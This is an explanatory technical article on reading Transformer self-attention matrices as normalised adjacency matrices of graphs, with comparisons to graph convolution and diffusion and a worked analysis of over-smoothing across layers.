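# Self-attention matrices read as normalised adjacency matrices of graphs: what the analogy explains about Transformers and where it breaks down

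## What does it mean to read an attention matrix as a graph?

Self-attention is the central operation of the Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It updates the vector for each piece of a text by mixing in the vectors of the other pieces. The mixing weights form the attention matrix, a square table with no negative entries whose rows each sum to one. A graph's row-normalised adjacency matrix has the same form. It lists the strengths of the connections between nodes, with each node's strengths divided by their total. An attention matrix therefore describes a graph whose nodes are the pieces of text, and researchers have used this reading to apply results about graphs to Transformers.

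### The parts of a Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation. Its input is a sequence of n tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has a vector of d numbers, its features, and these vectors are the rows of an n by d matrix X. In the paper's base model, d was 512. Transformers for images use patches of the picture as tokens.

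An attention step starts by multiplying the features of each token i by three learned matrices to give three shorter vectors: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The dot product q_i·k_j scores how much token i should draw on token j. The layer divides this score by √d_k, where d_k is the number of components in each query and key. Without this division, vectors with more components would tend to produce larger scores, because the dot product has variance d_k if the components of the query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores leave the next function, softmax, with gradients too small for training to work well.

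Softmax turns each row of scores into weights by taking the exponential of every score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials in that row. The weights Â_ij are positive and sum to one over j, and token i is said to "attend to" token j with weight Â_ij. These weights form the n by n attention matrix Â. The output for token i is the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j Â_ij v_j.

A head is one set of query, key and value matrices and the attention matrix it produces. The base model ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, with d_k = 64, then joined their outputs and multiplied them by another learned matrix, the output projection. Multiplying head h's value matrix by its share of the output projection gives a single value-output matrix W_h, so the head's whole contribution is Â X W_h.

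Apart from attention, every part of a Transformer block acts on each token separately. A residual connection adds the input of a step to its output. Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread. The feed-forward layer applies two linear maps with a non-linear function between them, using the same weights for every token. A block consists of an attention step and a feed-forward layer, each with its own residual connection and normalisation. The original encoder stacked six such blocks. Because attention is the only step in a block that moves information between tokens, a graph of the tokens mainly describes attention.

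### Graphs, degrees and random walks

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges joining pairs of them. In a directed graph each edge has a start and an end, and in a weighted graph each edge has a numerical weight. The adjacency matrix A lists these weights, with a zero wherever there is no edge. The degree of node i is the sum of row i, d_i = Σ_j A_ij, and the degree matrix D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) gives these standard definitions for undirected graphs, where A_ij = A_ji.

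A random walk on a graph is a sequence of chance moves from node to node. From node i, the walker moves to node j with probability A_ij / d_i, so it is more likely to follow heavier edges. The matrix of these probabilities is D⁻¹A, and dividing each row of A by its sum is called random-walk normalisation. A matrix is row-stochastic if its entries are non-negative and each row sums to one. Any such matrix is the transition matrix of a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one.

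In a directed graph, some fields read A_ij as an edge from i to j and others as an edge from j to i. *From Self-Attention to Connection Laplacian* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the second convention, which suits attention because information then flows along the edges. A_ij is the weight of the edge j → i, row i holds the weights of all the edges that enter token i, and the degree d_i is their sum. The random walker moves against the edges, from a receiving token back to one of its sources.

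### The identity

Take the tokens as nodes and give the edge from j to i the weight

A_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d_k).

An exponential is always positive, so this is a legitimate edge weight whatever the sign of the score. The degree of token i is the row sum

d_i = Σ_j exp(q_i·k_j / √d_k).

This sum is also the denominator of the softmax. Softmax divides A_ij by d_i, and therefore

Â_ij = A_ij / d_i, or in matrix form Â = D⁻¹A.

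The derivation is exact and assumes nothing about what the model has learned, so it holds for a network with random weights as well as for a trained one. In *Revisiting Over-smoothing in BERT from the Perspective of Graph*, Shi, Gao and colleagues (2022) state the identity without the factor 1/√d_k. The omission is harmless because the query matrix can absorb the factor.

Without a mask, the attention graph has an edge from every token to every token, including itself, because the exponential of a finite score is never zero. The graph is directed, because q_i·k_j and q_j·k_i generally differ. Models that generate text from left to right use a causal mask, which sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity. Their exponentials are then zero, so the mask deletes those edges, and softmax normalises the weights of the remaining edges. The weights also depend on the features, so the graph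 changes from sentence to sentence and from layer to layer.

The identity holds for one head in one layer. Lin and colleagues prove that the head's output, Â X W_h, is exactly one step of propagation on the graph, in which every edge applies the same linear map W_h to the features it carries. The graph therefore fully describes how that head moves information between tokens. A layer with several heads has several graphs and several maps, so a single Â may not describe it.

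Since Â is row-stochastic, it is also a transition matrix. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, read the entry Â_ij as the probability P(j | i) of moving from token i to token j. Looking up row i of an attention matrix, a common way to visualise attention, then gives the probabilities of where a walker starting at token i will be after one step. For analysis, Erel and colleagues also apply the same matrix several times and use the result to segment images. The model itself applies each attention matrix once and computes a new one in the next layer, so a walk through the whole network is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities change at every step.

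### An example with three tokens

Suppose a head produces the following exponentials for three tokens. Row 2, for example, comes from scaled scores of about 1.10, 1.79 and 0.

| Token | Row of A | Degree | Row of Â |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 2 | 3, 6, 1 | 10 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 2 | 5 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |

The edge from token 1 to token 2 has weight A_21 = 3, while the edge from token 2 to token 1 has weight A_12 = 1. Token 2 takes 30% of its new value from token 1, and token 1 takes 25% of its new value from token 2.

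Now give each token a single feature, with the value 1 for token 1 and 0 for the others, so that x = (1, 0, 0). Leave the value-output matrix out for simplicity. One averaging step gives

- token 1: 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5
- token 2: 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.3
- token 3: 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.2

The vector Âx = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is the first column of Â, and it shows how far the mark on token 1 has spread. The gap between the largest and smallest values has shrunk from 1 to 0.3. Graph researchers call this effect over-smoothing when it builds up over many layers.

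A walker who starts at token 1 has a different distribution after one step, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which is the first row of Â. The row lists how much token 1 draws from each token, and the first column lists how much each token draws from token 1. The two are easy to confuse here because both sum to one. Every row must sum to one, but the first column does so only by coincidence, since the second column sums to 1.25 and the third to 0.75. Averaging leaves a feature unchanged if it has the same value for all tokens, but it does not generally preserve the feature's total over the tokens.

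### What the normalisation discards

The degrees 4, 10 and 5 cannot be recovered from Â. Multiplying the first row of A by ten gives (20, 10, 10) and raises the degree of token 1 to 40, but the normalised row is still (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The same holds for any row and any positive constant, so infinitely many weighted graphs share one attention matrix. One of them has Â as its adjacency matrix, with every degree equal to one.

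Multiplying row i of A by a constant means adding a constant to all the scores of token i. For instance, some Transformers add a fixed bias vector b to every key, which changes each score in row i by the same amount, q_i·b/√d_k, and softmax cancels this change. The attention matrix therefore preserves the differences between the scores in a row but not their overall level.

The loss matters because degree is often the first thing one wants to know about a node. In a network of messages between people, for example, it distinguishes busy people from isolated ones. Attention gives every token the same total intake, whatever its scores. Only the amount a token supplies can vary. Here the column sums are 1, 1.25 and 0.75, so token 2 supplies more than token 3. Calling tokens in an attention graph "highly connected" can therefore refer only to the attention they receive from others.

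*Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!* (2023) wrongly describes the attention matrix as a "symmetrically normalized adjacency matrix". The formula it gives divides by row sums, whereas symmetric normalisation, D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2), divides each A_ij by √(d_i d_j). Applied to the example, symmetric normalisation would turn the first row into roughly (0.5, 0.16, 0.22). This row sums to 0.88, so it can't be a set of attention weights or transition probabilities, which must sum to 1.

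### How the idea developed

Attention and graphs were first combined in work on data that already came as graphs. A graph neural network updates the features of each node by combining those of its neighbours. In *Graph Attention Networks*, Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) gave such a network softmax weights, so that a node could draw more on some neighbours than on others. They tested it on citation networks and on networks of interacting proteins. They computed the scores with a small neural network, whereas the Transformer uses a dot product, but the normalisation was the same. They also noted that every node could attend to every other, "dropping all structural information", but chose to restrict attention to the neighbours that the data supplied. A Transformer for text has no such list of neighbours, and computes all its edge weights from the features.

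Two 2018 papers described the Transformer's attention in terms of graphs. *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* (Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani, 2018) modelled the input as a "labeled, directed, fully-connected graph" and attached learned vectors to its edges to encode the distance between tokens. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) placed self-attention inside a general scheme for networks that compute on graphs. In this scheme, each edge carries an unnormalised attention weight, and the receiving node divides by the sum of the weights on its incoming edges. The resulting weights form a normalised adjacency matrix, though the paper does not use that term.

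Shi and colleagues stated it in that form for BERT, a Transformer that represents each word using the text on both sides of it. They drew the graph for the phrase "worth the effort to watch." and wrote out Â = D⁻¹A. They wanted to explain why the token features in BERT grow alike in the upper layers, a problem already known in graph neural networks. They also noted that, unlike in the usual graph setting, the attention graph is directed, uses random-walk normalisation, and has weights that change from layer to layer. *Centered Self-Attention Layers* (2023) repeated the identity and credited it to earlier work.

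*Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, 2025) extended the comparison from the attention matrix to the whole layer. In this account, each token sends a message to every other, attention computes a weighted sum of the messages, and the residual connection, normalisation and feed-forward layer together update the receiving node. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (2025) applied the graph reading by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers into one graph of information flow. *A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing* (Arroyo, Barbero and colleagues, March 2026) brought together research on Transformers and graph neural networks. It treats attention as a learned adjacency operator and compares how signals fade or blur in both kinds of network.

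### Identity and analogy

The equation Â = D⁻¹A is true by algebra, so no experiment could refute it, and it carries little information about Transformers in particular. It would hold for any mechanism that takes weighted averages, because every row-stochastic matrix is the random-walk normalisation of some graph, if only the graph whose weighted adjacency matrix is that matrix itself. The equation is useful because it lets us apply tools such as random walks and the theory of Markov chains to Â without further argument. However, many textbook results on graphs assume an undirected graph, and attention graphs are directed. These results include most of those in the tutorial by von Luxburg that Shi and colleagues cite for the normalised matrix.

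Arroyo and colleagues use the analogy to predict behaviour. Because both architectures mix features with a learned adjacency matrix, they write, "we should expect them to share similar pitfalls and learning dynamics". This follows only if the mixing by Â dominates what happens to the features, but W_h, the residual connections, the normalisation and the feed-forward layers also act on them in every block. Another reason to doubt the prediction is that Shi and colleagues attribute over-smoothing in graph networks mainly to the repeated use of the same adjacency matrix, whereas a Transformer computes a new one in each layer.

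Researchers who accept the same equations also expect different things from them. Joshi stresses that a fully connected graph lets Transformers avoid the defects of sparse graphs fixed in advance, where a signal between distant nodes must pass through many others. Arroyo and colleagues stress that averaging over all tokens can itself make their representations more alike. Both can be right, because Joshi's point concerns how far a signal must travel and Arroyo's concerns what repeated averaging does to it. We can't tell from the form of Â alone which effect matters more in a given model, because that depends on the learned weights and the rest of the block.

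## How close is an attention layer to graph convolution and to diffusion?

Like attention, graph neural networks average features with a normalised adjacency matrix, but their graphs come with the data. Solving the heat equation on a graph numerically involves the same kind of averaging. The three formulas are nearly the same, but some well-known results about graph networks and heat flow rest on assumptions that do not hold for attention.

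### Four update rules

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN) to classify the nodes of a graph when only a few have labels. One of their test graphs was Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers joined by citations, with 20 labelled papers per subject. The GCN first adds an edge from every node to itself. If A is the adjacency matrix with these self-loops and D is its degree matrix, each layer averages node features with the symmetrically normalised matrix S = D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2).

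| Model | New features of node i |
|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | σ(Σ_j S_ij x_j W) |
| Graph attention network | σ(Σ_j α_ij x_j W), over the neighbours j of i |
| General message passing | U(x_i, Σ_j M(x_i, x_j, e_ij)), over the neighbours j of i |
| Attention head with residual connection | x_i + Σ_j Â_ij x_j W_h |

Here x_i is row i of X, W is a learned matrix, and σ is a non-linear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The general form comes from *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017). In it, M computes a message from the features of two nodes and any data e_ij on the edge between them. U then combines the sum of the messages a node receives with that node's old features. At least eight earlier models fit this scheme.

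The attention weights Â_ij correspond to S_ij and α_ij, and W_h corresponds to W. The remaining differences are σ and the separate x_i. An attention head applies no non-linear function after averaging; the Transformer's non-linearity is in the softmax and the feed-forward layer. The residual connection adds x_i unchanged, whereas a GCN node keeps its old features only through its self-loop, where W transforms them along with its neighbours' features. Shi and colleagues therefore compare attention with a GCN that has a residual connection, X + ReLU(SXW), which is a closer match.

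Attention fits the general scheme if U divides by the degree d_i, as in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*. M cannot do this division because it may depend only on the two nodes that an edge joins.

The match with graph attention networks is inexact. Veličković and colleagues score the edge between nodes i and j by concatenating the nodes' transformed features, taking the dot product with a learned vector and applying LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.2. The dot product is the sum of one part that depends on i and another that depends on j, and LeakyReLU preserves order, so two nodes with the same neighbours must rank them in the same order. In a Transformer, a verb can give its highest weight to its subject while an adjective in the same sentence gives its highest weight to a different noun. Joshi presents a formal equivalence between the two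 architectures, but writes the graph attention network with dot-product scores, so the equivalence does not cover the original model.

### What the differences change

Kipf and Welling treat citations as two-way links, which makes S symmetric. Their derivation depends on two properties of symmetric matrices, real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors. It starts with filters that strengthen or weaken each eigenvector's share of the features, as an audio filter does with frequencies, and simplifies them until little more than S remains. Attention graphs are directed, so Â generally lacks these properties. For example, the three-token attention matrix from the previous section has eigenvalues 1 and roughly 0.25 ± 0.11i. Complex eigenvalues cannot occur on an undirected graph with either normalisation, so the theory of graph filters does not directly apply to attention.

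The normalisation determines what fully mixed features look like. Averaging with Â leaves features unchanged if they are equal for all tokens, while averaging with S does so if they are proportional to √d_i. Li, Han and Wu (2018), in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, proved that repeated averaging on a connected undirected graph with self-loops leads to these two states. (The formula in their theorem has 1/√d_i, but their text and a direct check both give √d_i.) After full mixing, a node of degree 4 and a node of degree 9 would have features in the ratio 2 to 3 in a GCN, but identical features under attention.

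When all tokens have the same features, multiplying by any row-stochastic matrix also leaves them unchanged. The fully mixed state is therefore the same for every layer, even if each layer has a different graph. Under symmetric normalisation, the mixed state would depend on the graph's degrees and could differ between layers. Shi and colleagues rely on having the same mixed state throughout to apply one over-smoothing theorem to all the layers of BERT.

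A GCN also differs from attention in giving weight zero to every pair of nodes without an edge, so k layers carry information at most k steps through the graph. Because an unmasked attention head gives every pair of tokens a positive weight, a single layer can carry information between any two of them, but this requires a table of n² weights for n tokens. *Convolution, attention and structure embedding* (2019) notes that for the largest networks of publications, with up to 50,000 nodes, such a table would have on the order of a billion entries, and that the mask in graph attention networks avoids this.

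### A graph rebuilt at every layer

A GCN uses the same S in every layer. A Transformer computes new attention matrices in each layer from the current features, though the matrices may not differ much between layers. Shi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the attention matrices of successive layers in BERT and two related models. The matrices changed in the first few layers and became stable in the upper ones. In BERT, the matrices of the last eight layers were very similar.

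They then made groups of BERT's 12 layers share their attention matrices and tested the results on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. FLOPs count the arithmetic operations in the attention modules.

| Layers that share attention | GLUE average | Attention FLOPs (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 83.8 | 2.7 |
| 9 to 12 | 83.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 to 12 | 83.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 to 12 | 81.3 | 1.2 |
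| 1 to 12 | 80.9 | 1.1 |

Sharing across layers 5 to 12 cut FLOPs by 44.4% and lowered performance by 0.4 points. Shi and colleagues conclude that sharing does no harm, which is a little generous. Accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 85.4% to 84.0%, while the score on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, rose from 62.1 to 64.1. They don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so it is hard to tell which of these changes are noise. The drop of more than two points when layers 3 and 4 are included is easier to believe, because scores fell by at least 0.5 points on all eight tasks.

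Each sentence still has its own graph in this experiment, and each layer keeps its own value-output matrices and feed-forward layer. The upper two thirds of BERT can apparently run much like a GCN on a graph that the lower layers produce. Shi and colleagues attribute over-smoothing in graph networks to repeated averaging over the same graph, so rebuilding the graph at each layer gives a Transformer little protection if the rebuilt graphs are nearly the same.

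### Attention as a diffusion step

In heat flow, the temperature at each point moves towards the temperature around it. On a graph, the Laplacian measures the gap between a node and its surroundings. With random-walk normalisation it is L = I − Â, where I is the identity matrix. Because row i of Â sums to one,

(LX)_i = x_i − Σ_j Â_ij x_j = Σ_j Â_ij (x_i − x_j).

The heat equation on the graph is dX/dt = −LX. Euler's method, the simplest way to solve it numerically, replaces the continuous change with steps of length τ:

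X − τLX = X − τ(I − Â)X = (1 − τ)X + τÂX.

Each token's new features are 1 − τ times its old features plus τ times the attention average. Li and colleagues call this Laplacian smoothing and note that the averaging in a GCN is the case τ = 1 with symmetric normalisation. With the three-token matrix given earlier, τ = ½ and x = (1, 0, 0), the step gives (0.75, 0.15, 0.1). As long as τ lies between 0 and 1, every new value is a weighted average of old ones, so each feature stays within its original range across the tokens.

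A Transformer's residual layer computes X + ÂXW, where W is the value-output matrix of its single head. If W is the identity, then

X + ÂX = 2(½X + ½ÂX),

which is twice a diffusion step with τ = ½. A layer normalisation after the addition removes the factor of two, because it rescales every token's vector anyway.

The residual layer computes twice a diffusion step only when W is the identity. If all tokens have the same features c, averaging changes nothing, so twice a diffusion step returns 2c, while the residual layer returns c + cW. These are equal only if cW = c, and the identity is the only W that satisfies this for every c. If the factor can differ from two, W must still be a multiple of the identity. When W = wI with w > 0, the layer computes 1 + w times a diffusion step with τ = w/(1 + w).

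Training does not constrain W to be a multiple of the identity. W can mix the components of the features, which diffusion never does, and it can reverse signs. Suppose that W multiplies one direction in feature space by −½, and that the tokens' components in that direction are again (1, 0, 0). The layer returns (0.75, −0.15, −0.1). The mean has halved, from 0.33 to 0.17, but the gap between the largest and smallest values has shrunk only from 1 to 0.9. Relative to their mean, the tokens are further apart than before, which is the reverse of what diffusion does.

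Even when W is the identity, attention differs from ordinary heat flow. Heat flow keeps the total heat constant, whereas attention can change the sum of the token vectors because the columns of Â need not sum to one. If Â has complex eigenvalues, differences between tokens also oscillate as they fade, which never happens to heat on an undirected graph.

### Models that make the diffusion explicit

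In *GRAND*, Chamberlain, Rowbottom and colleagues (2021) built a graph network from the heat equation. It encodes the node features, solves dX/dt = (Â(X) − I)X over a time interval, and decodes the result. The steps of the numerical solver replace layers. The weights come from scaled dot-product attention, restricted to the edges of the given graph and averaged over heads. Chamberlain and colleagues prove that the Euler scheme is stable for 0 < τ < 1, and they equate an Euler step with a graph attention layer that has a residual connection and no non-linearity. By the argument above, this equivalence also requires W to be a multiple of the identity. GRAND has no W inside the diffusion and uses the same attention parameters at every step. Ordinary Transformers have neither restriction.

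On Cora, GRAND classified 84.7% of the test papers correctly when it held the attention weights fixed during diffusion, compared with 81.9% for a GCN and 82.8% for a graph attention network. Recomputing the weights at every step gave 83.6%, and the fixed version also scored higher on the other two citation networks with the standard splits. This agrees with the attention-sharing result in BERT, although the task is quite different.

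GRAND also kept its accuracy as the number of steps grew, while the accuracy of GCNs with and without residual connections fell by half after four layers. Pure diffusion should eventually make connected nodes alike. Chamberlain and colleagues explain GRAND's stable accuracy by arguing that the learned graph nearly splits into separate pieces, each with its own final state. (For the fixed-weight version they give this state as the degree vector, but since the rows of Â sum to one, it is equal features within each piece.) In a demonstration on images of handwritten digits, the learned weights let features spread mainly within the digit or within the background, which preserved the image, while diffusion with constant weights blurred it.

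Other work derives attention from an energy that each layer lowers. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *SGFormer*, state that for any attention weights c_ij, the step (1 − τ)x_i + τ Σ_j c_ij x_j is a step of gradient descent on

Σ_i ‖x_i − x_i^old‖² + λ Σ_ij c_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖²,

where λ sets the balance between staying near the old features and agreeing with other nodes. The statement is too broad. Each node appears in the second sum both as a receiver and as a source, so its gradient at the old features is 2λ Σ_j (c_ij + c_ji)(x_i − x_j). The attention step contains only c_ij. The two match, with half the step size that the theorem gives, if the weights are symmetric, but in general they do not match on a directed graph.

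The derivation also holds the weights constant while the features change. *A charge-preserving method for solving graph neural diffusion networks* (2023) differentiates with weights that depend on the features, and the product rule adds terms that are missing from the equation behind GRAND. *DIFFormer* (2023) starts from a different energy, which replaces the weighted distance between two nodes with a function δ of their squared distance. The gradient of this energy contains the slope of δ at each distance, which acts as the edge weight. The weights can then change with the features without adding extra terms, but they depend only on distance and are symmetric before any normalisation. A Transformer's attention weights have neither property because it uses separate query and key matrices.

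*Transformers from Diffusion* (2024) extends the energy argument to a range of message-passing networks and Transformers. The models in its experiments also feed each node's initial features back in as a source term, which counteracts full mixing.

Wu and colleagues also prove that a single attention step can reproduce the output of any number of steps, because a product of row-stochastic matrices is itself row-stochastic. The theorem leaves out the value-output matrices and feed-forward layers. It shows that suitable weights exist, but these depend on the features at every intermediate layer, so a single layer might be unable to compute them from its input. SGFormer did well with one attention layer and one head on benchmarks of up to 0.1 billion nodes, and more layers brought little gain. Its attention omits the softmax, so some weights can be negative, and the model blends the result with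 the output of a graph network that runs on the given edges. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a language model could work with one layer.

Sander, Ablin and colleagues (2021) instead changed the normalisation in *Sinkformers*, replacing softmax with Sinkhorn's algorithm, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of a positive matrix until each sums to one. Averaging with such a doubly stochastic matrix preserves the total of each feature across tokens, just as heat flow preserves total heat. They show that, with suitable rescaling of the attention matrices and the depth, Sinkformers perform heat diffusion in the limit of infinitely many tokens. The change improved accuracy on vision and language tasks, most clearly in classifying 3D shapes.

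Sander and colleagues justify the new normalisation partly by observing that ordinary softmax attention drifts towards doubly stochastic matrices during training. In a model with a causal mask, this drift cannot go far without stopping the movement of information between tokens, because the only doubly stochastic matrix that respects the mask is the identity. The first token attends only to itself, with weight one, so the first column can sum to one only if no later token attends to the first. The second token must then attend only to itself, and the same argument applies to each later token in turn.

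### Transformers as graph networks without a given graph

Joshi calls Transformers "Graph Neural Networks currently winning the hardware lottery". An idea wins the hardware lottery when it prevails because it suits the available hardware. Attention over all pairs of tokens consists of dense matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very fast. Message passing on a sparse graph must look up each node's neighbours and collect their features, which is slower on the same processors. Joshi says training speeds differ by orders of magnitude but gives no measurements.

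One objection is that a complete graph on n nodes contains no information except n, whereas the edges in a GCN are data and can greatly improve accuracy. On Cora, Li and colleagues found that a two-layer GCN reached 79.8% accuracy, while an ordinary two-layer network that classified each paper from its own features alone reached 55.9%. A complete graph with equal weights would have given every paper the same average features and made classification impossible. Attention can do better only by inferring useful weights from the features.

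This is consistent with Joshi's classification, because the message-passing formula does not require the edges to come from outside. *Graph Variate Neural Networks* (Roy, Moshfeghi and Smith, 2025) remarks that graph networks assume an existing graph, but the network it presents builds one from the signal, such as recordings of brain activity, and updates it at every time step. Joshi adds that many problems have no known graph, and that large Transformers can learn some of the structure built into graph networks, such as a preference for nearby nodes, if they receive hints about position.

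The claim about hardware is harder to accept as a general explanation. Where a useful graph exists, designers tend to build it into the model. Arroyo and colleagues describe graph Transformers that use the known edges to mask attention, bias its scores or supply extra features. Dense attention also loses its advantage as graphs grow. Joshi makes an exception for very sparse and billion-node graphs, but Wu and colleagues found that a softmax version of SGFormer ran out of memory at only 40,000 nodes, where their linear version needed 1.5 gigabytes. Text suits dense attention for reasons besides hardware, since a sentence has no ready-made graph and usually has far fewer tokens than a citation network has papers.

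## What does applying attention again and again do to token features?

Suppose a Transformer consisted only of attention, so that each layer replaced the token features X with ÂX. Every token would repeatedly take a weighted average of all the tokens, and their features would eventually become nearly identical. If every layer uses the same attention matrix, differences between tokens shrink by a roughly constant factor per layer. If each layer computes its matrix from the current features, as a Transformer does, they can shrink much faster once the tokens are nearly alike.

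### Measures of sameness

The most direct measure is the deviation from the token mean. If x̄ is the average of the token vectors x_i, the deviation is

μ(X) = √(Σ_i ‖x_i − x̄‖²).

It is zero exactly when all tokens have the same features. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Oversmoothing in Attention-Based Graph Neural Networks*, use this measure. (They are a different group from the authors of SGFormer.)

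Work on graph networks more often uses the Dirichlet energy, the sum of ‖x_i − x_j‖² over the edges of the graph. On a complete graph it equals nμ(X)² if each pair counts once, so for unmasked attention the two measures carry the same information. Some researchers first divide each node's features by √d_i. The energy is then zero in the fully mixed state of a GCN, where features are proportional to √d_i, but not when all features are equal. *Analysis of Dirichlet Energies as Over-smoothing Measures* (2025) points out that this scaled version is therefore not a valid measure of equal features. *Position* (2026) uses the scaled version only for GCNs and keeps the plain energy for networks with graph attention.

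Mean cosine similarity is the average, over pairs of tokens, of the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It ignores the vectors' lengths. The effective rank estimates how many directions the features occupy. It uses the singular values σ_k of X, which measure how much of X lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. With p_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j,

effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k).

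The result is 1 if all the token vectors are multiples of one vector, and it is largest when all the singular values are equal.

These measures can disagree even for two tokens with two features each:

| Token vectors | Deviation | Cosine | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (3, 0) | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 1.41 | −1 | 1 |
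| (10, 1) and (10, −1) | 1.41 | 0.98 | 1.36 |

Dividing all features by 100 brings the deviation close to zero, although the tokens remain perpendicular. The vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a cosine of 1, even though their deviation is clearly above zero. Opposite vectors have both the lowest possible cosine and the lowest possible rank. In the last row, a large shared component hides a difference that the deviation fully measures.

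Researchers disagree about which measure to use. *A Survey on Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) rejects the cosine because it can indicate perfect similarity between nodes with different features, and recommends the Dirichlet energy. Zhang, Higham and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?*, object that the energy also falls when features merely shrink. They trained graph networks at eight depths, from 2 to 24 layers, on seven datasets and correlated accuracy with the logarithm of each measure. The average correlation was 0.91 for the effective rank and 0.16 for the mean cosine distance. For the Dirichlet energy it was −0.72, so less accurate networks tended to have more energy, not less. The result favours rank as a warning sign, but rank and accuracy might both fall with depth for separate reasons.

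The choice of measure matters less in attention without value-output matrices. Averaging removes the differences between tokens but leaves a common vector, and unless that vector is zero, all the measures eventually agree. With a single feature, X has one column and its rank is always 1, so the simplest measure is the spread, the largest value minus the smallest.

### The same graph in every layer

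Suppose a feature's values across the tokens range from m to M, and every attention weight is at least δ > 0. Each token puts weight at least δ on the token with value m, so its new value is at most M − δ(M − m). By the same argument, its new value is at least m + δ(M − m). Each step therefore multiplies the spread M − m by at most 1 − 2δ, so the spread converges to zero over repeated steps.

This holds for any starting feature, including one that is 1 for token j and 0 for the others. Applying Â to that feature k times gives column j of Âᵏ. The entries within each column of Âᵏ therefore approach a common value as k grows, so all the rows approach the same row π.

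The three-token matrix from the earlier sections has the rows (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). Starting again from x = (1, 0, 0), it gives:

| Steps | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.3525 | 0.335 | 0.0175 |
| limit | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0 |

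Token 2 overtakes token 1 at the third step. This is the oscillation that complex eigenvalues cause in a directed graph.

One more averaging step must leave the common row unchanged, so πÂ = π. The solution whose entries sum to one is π = (8, 10, 5)/23. Every token's feature therefore approaches 8/23 of token 1's original feature plus 10/23 of token 2's plus 5/23 of token 3's. Since only token 1 started with a non-zero value, the limit is 8/23, or about 0.348.

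On an undirected graph, π_i is node i's share of the total degree, so there would be no equation to solve. This works because Σ_i d_i Â_ij = Σ_i A_ij, the sum of column j of A, which equals d_j when A is symmetric. In the example, the degrees are 4, 10 and 5 but the column sums are 6, 9 and 4, so the degree shares (4, 10, 5)/19 would give a limit of 0.21 instead of 0.348. The total attention each token receives in one step also gives the wrong weights, since the totals of 1, 1.25 and 0.75 are shares of 0.33, 0.42 and 0.25. In a directed graph, a token's long-run weight depends on who attends to it, who attends to those tokens, and so on.

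*Centered Self-Attention Layers* uses powers of one matrix to argue that Transformers over-smooth. Its proof assumes that Â has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors, which attention matrices generally lack. The conclusion about powers still holds without this assumption, by the argument from the spread. The proof also treats the attention matrix as the same in every layer because the layers share their query and key matrices. But sharing these weights does not make the attention matrices equal, because the features change from layer to layer.

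### A different graph in every layer

When the matrices differ, eigenvalues are of little use, since those of a product do not follow from those of its factors. The Dobrushin coefficient κ avoids this problem. It is half the largest L1 distance between two rows:

κ(Â) = ½ max_{i,k} Σ_j |Â_ij − Â_kj| = 1 − min_{i,k} Σ_j min(Â_ij, Â_kj).

The second expression measures overlap. If two tokens place 65% of their weight in the same way, that part contributes equally to both of their new values. Only the remaining 35% can make them differ, and by no more than 35% of the spread. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, give this classical argument in full and conclude that

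spread(Âx) ≤ κ(Â) · spread(x).

In the example, the L1 distance between rows 1 and 2 is 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.7, and the distance for each of the other two pairs is 0.6. κ is half the largest distance, or 0.35. The bound is exact for x = (1, 0, 1), whose average (0.75, 0.4, 0.6) has a spread of 0.35. For x = (1, 0, 0) the spread fell to 0.3.

Because the bound holds for every x, it applies to each layer in turn, and the coefficients multiply:

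κ(Â_L ⋯ Â_1) ≤ κ(Â_L) ⋯ κ(Â_1).

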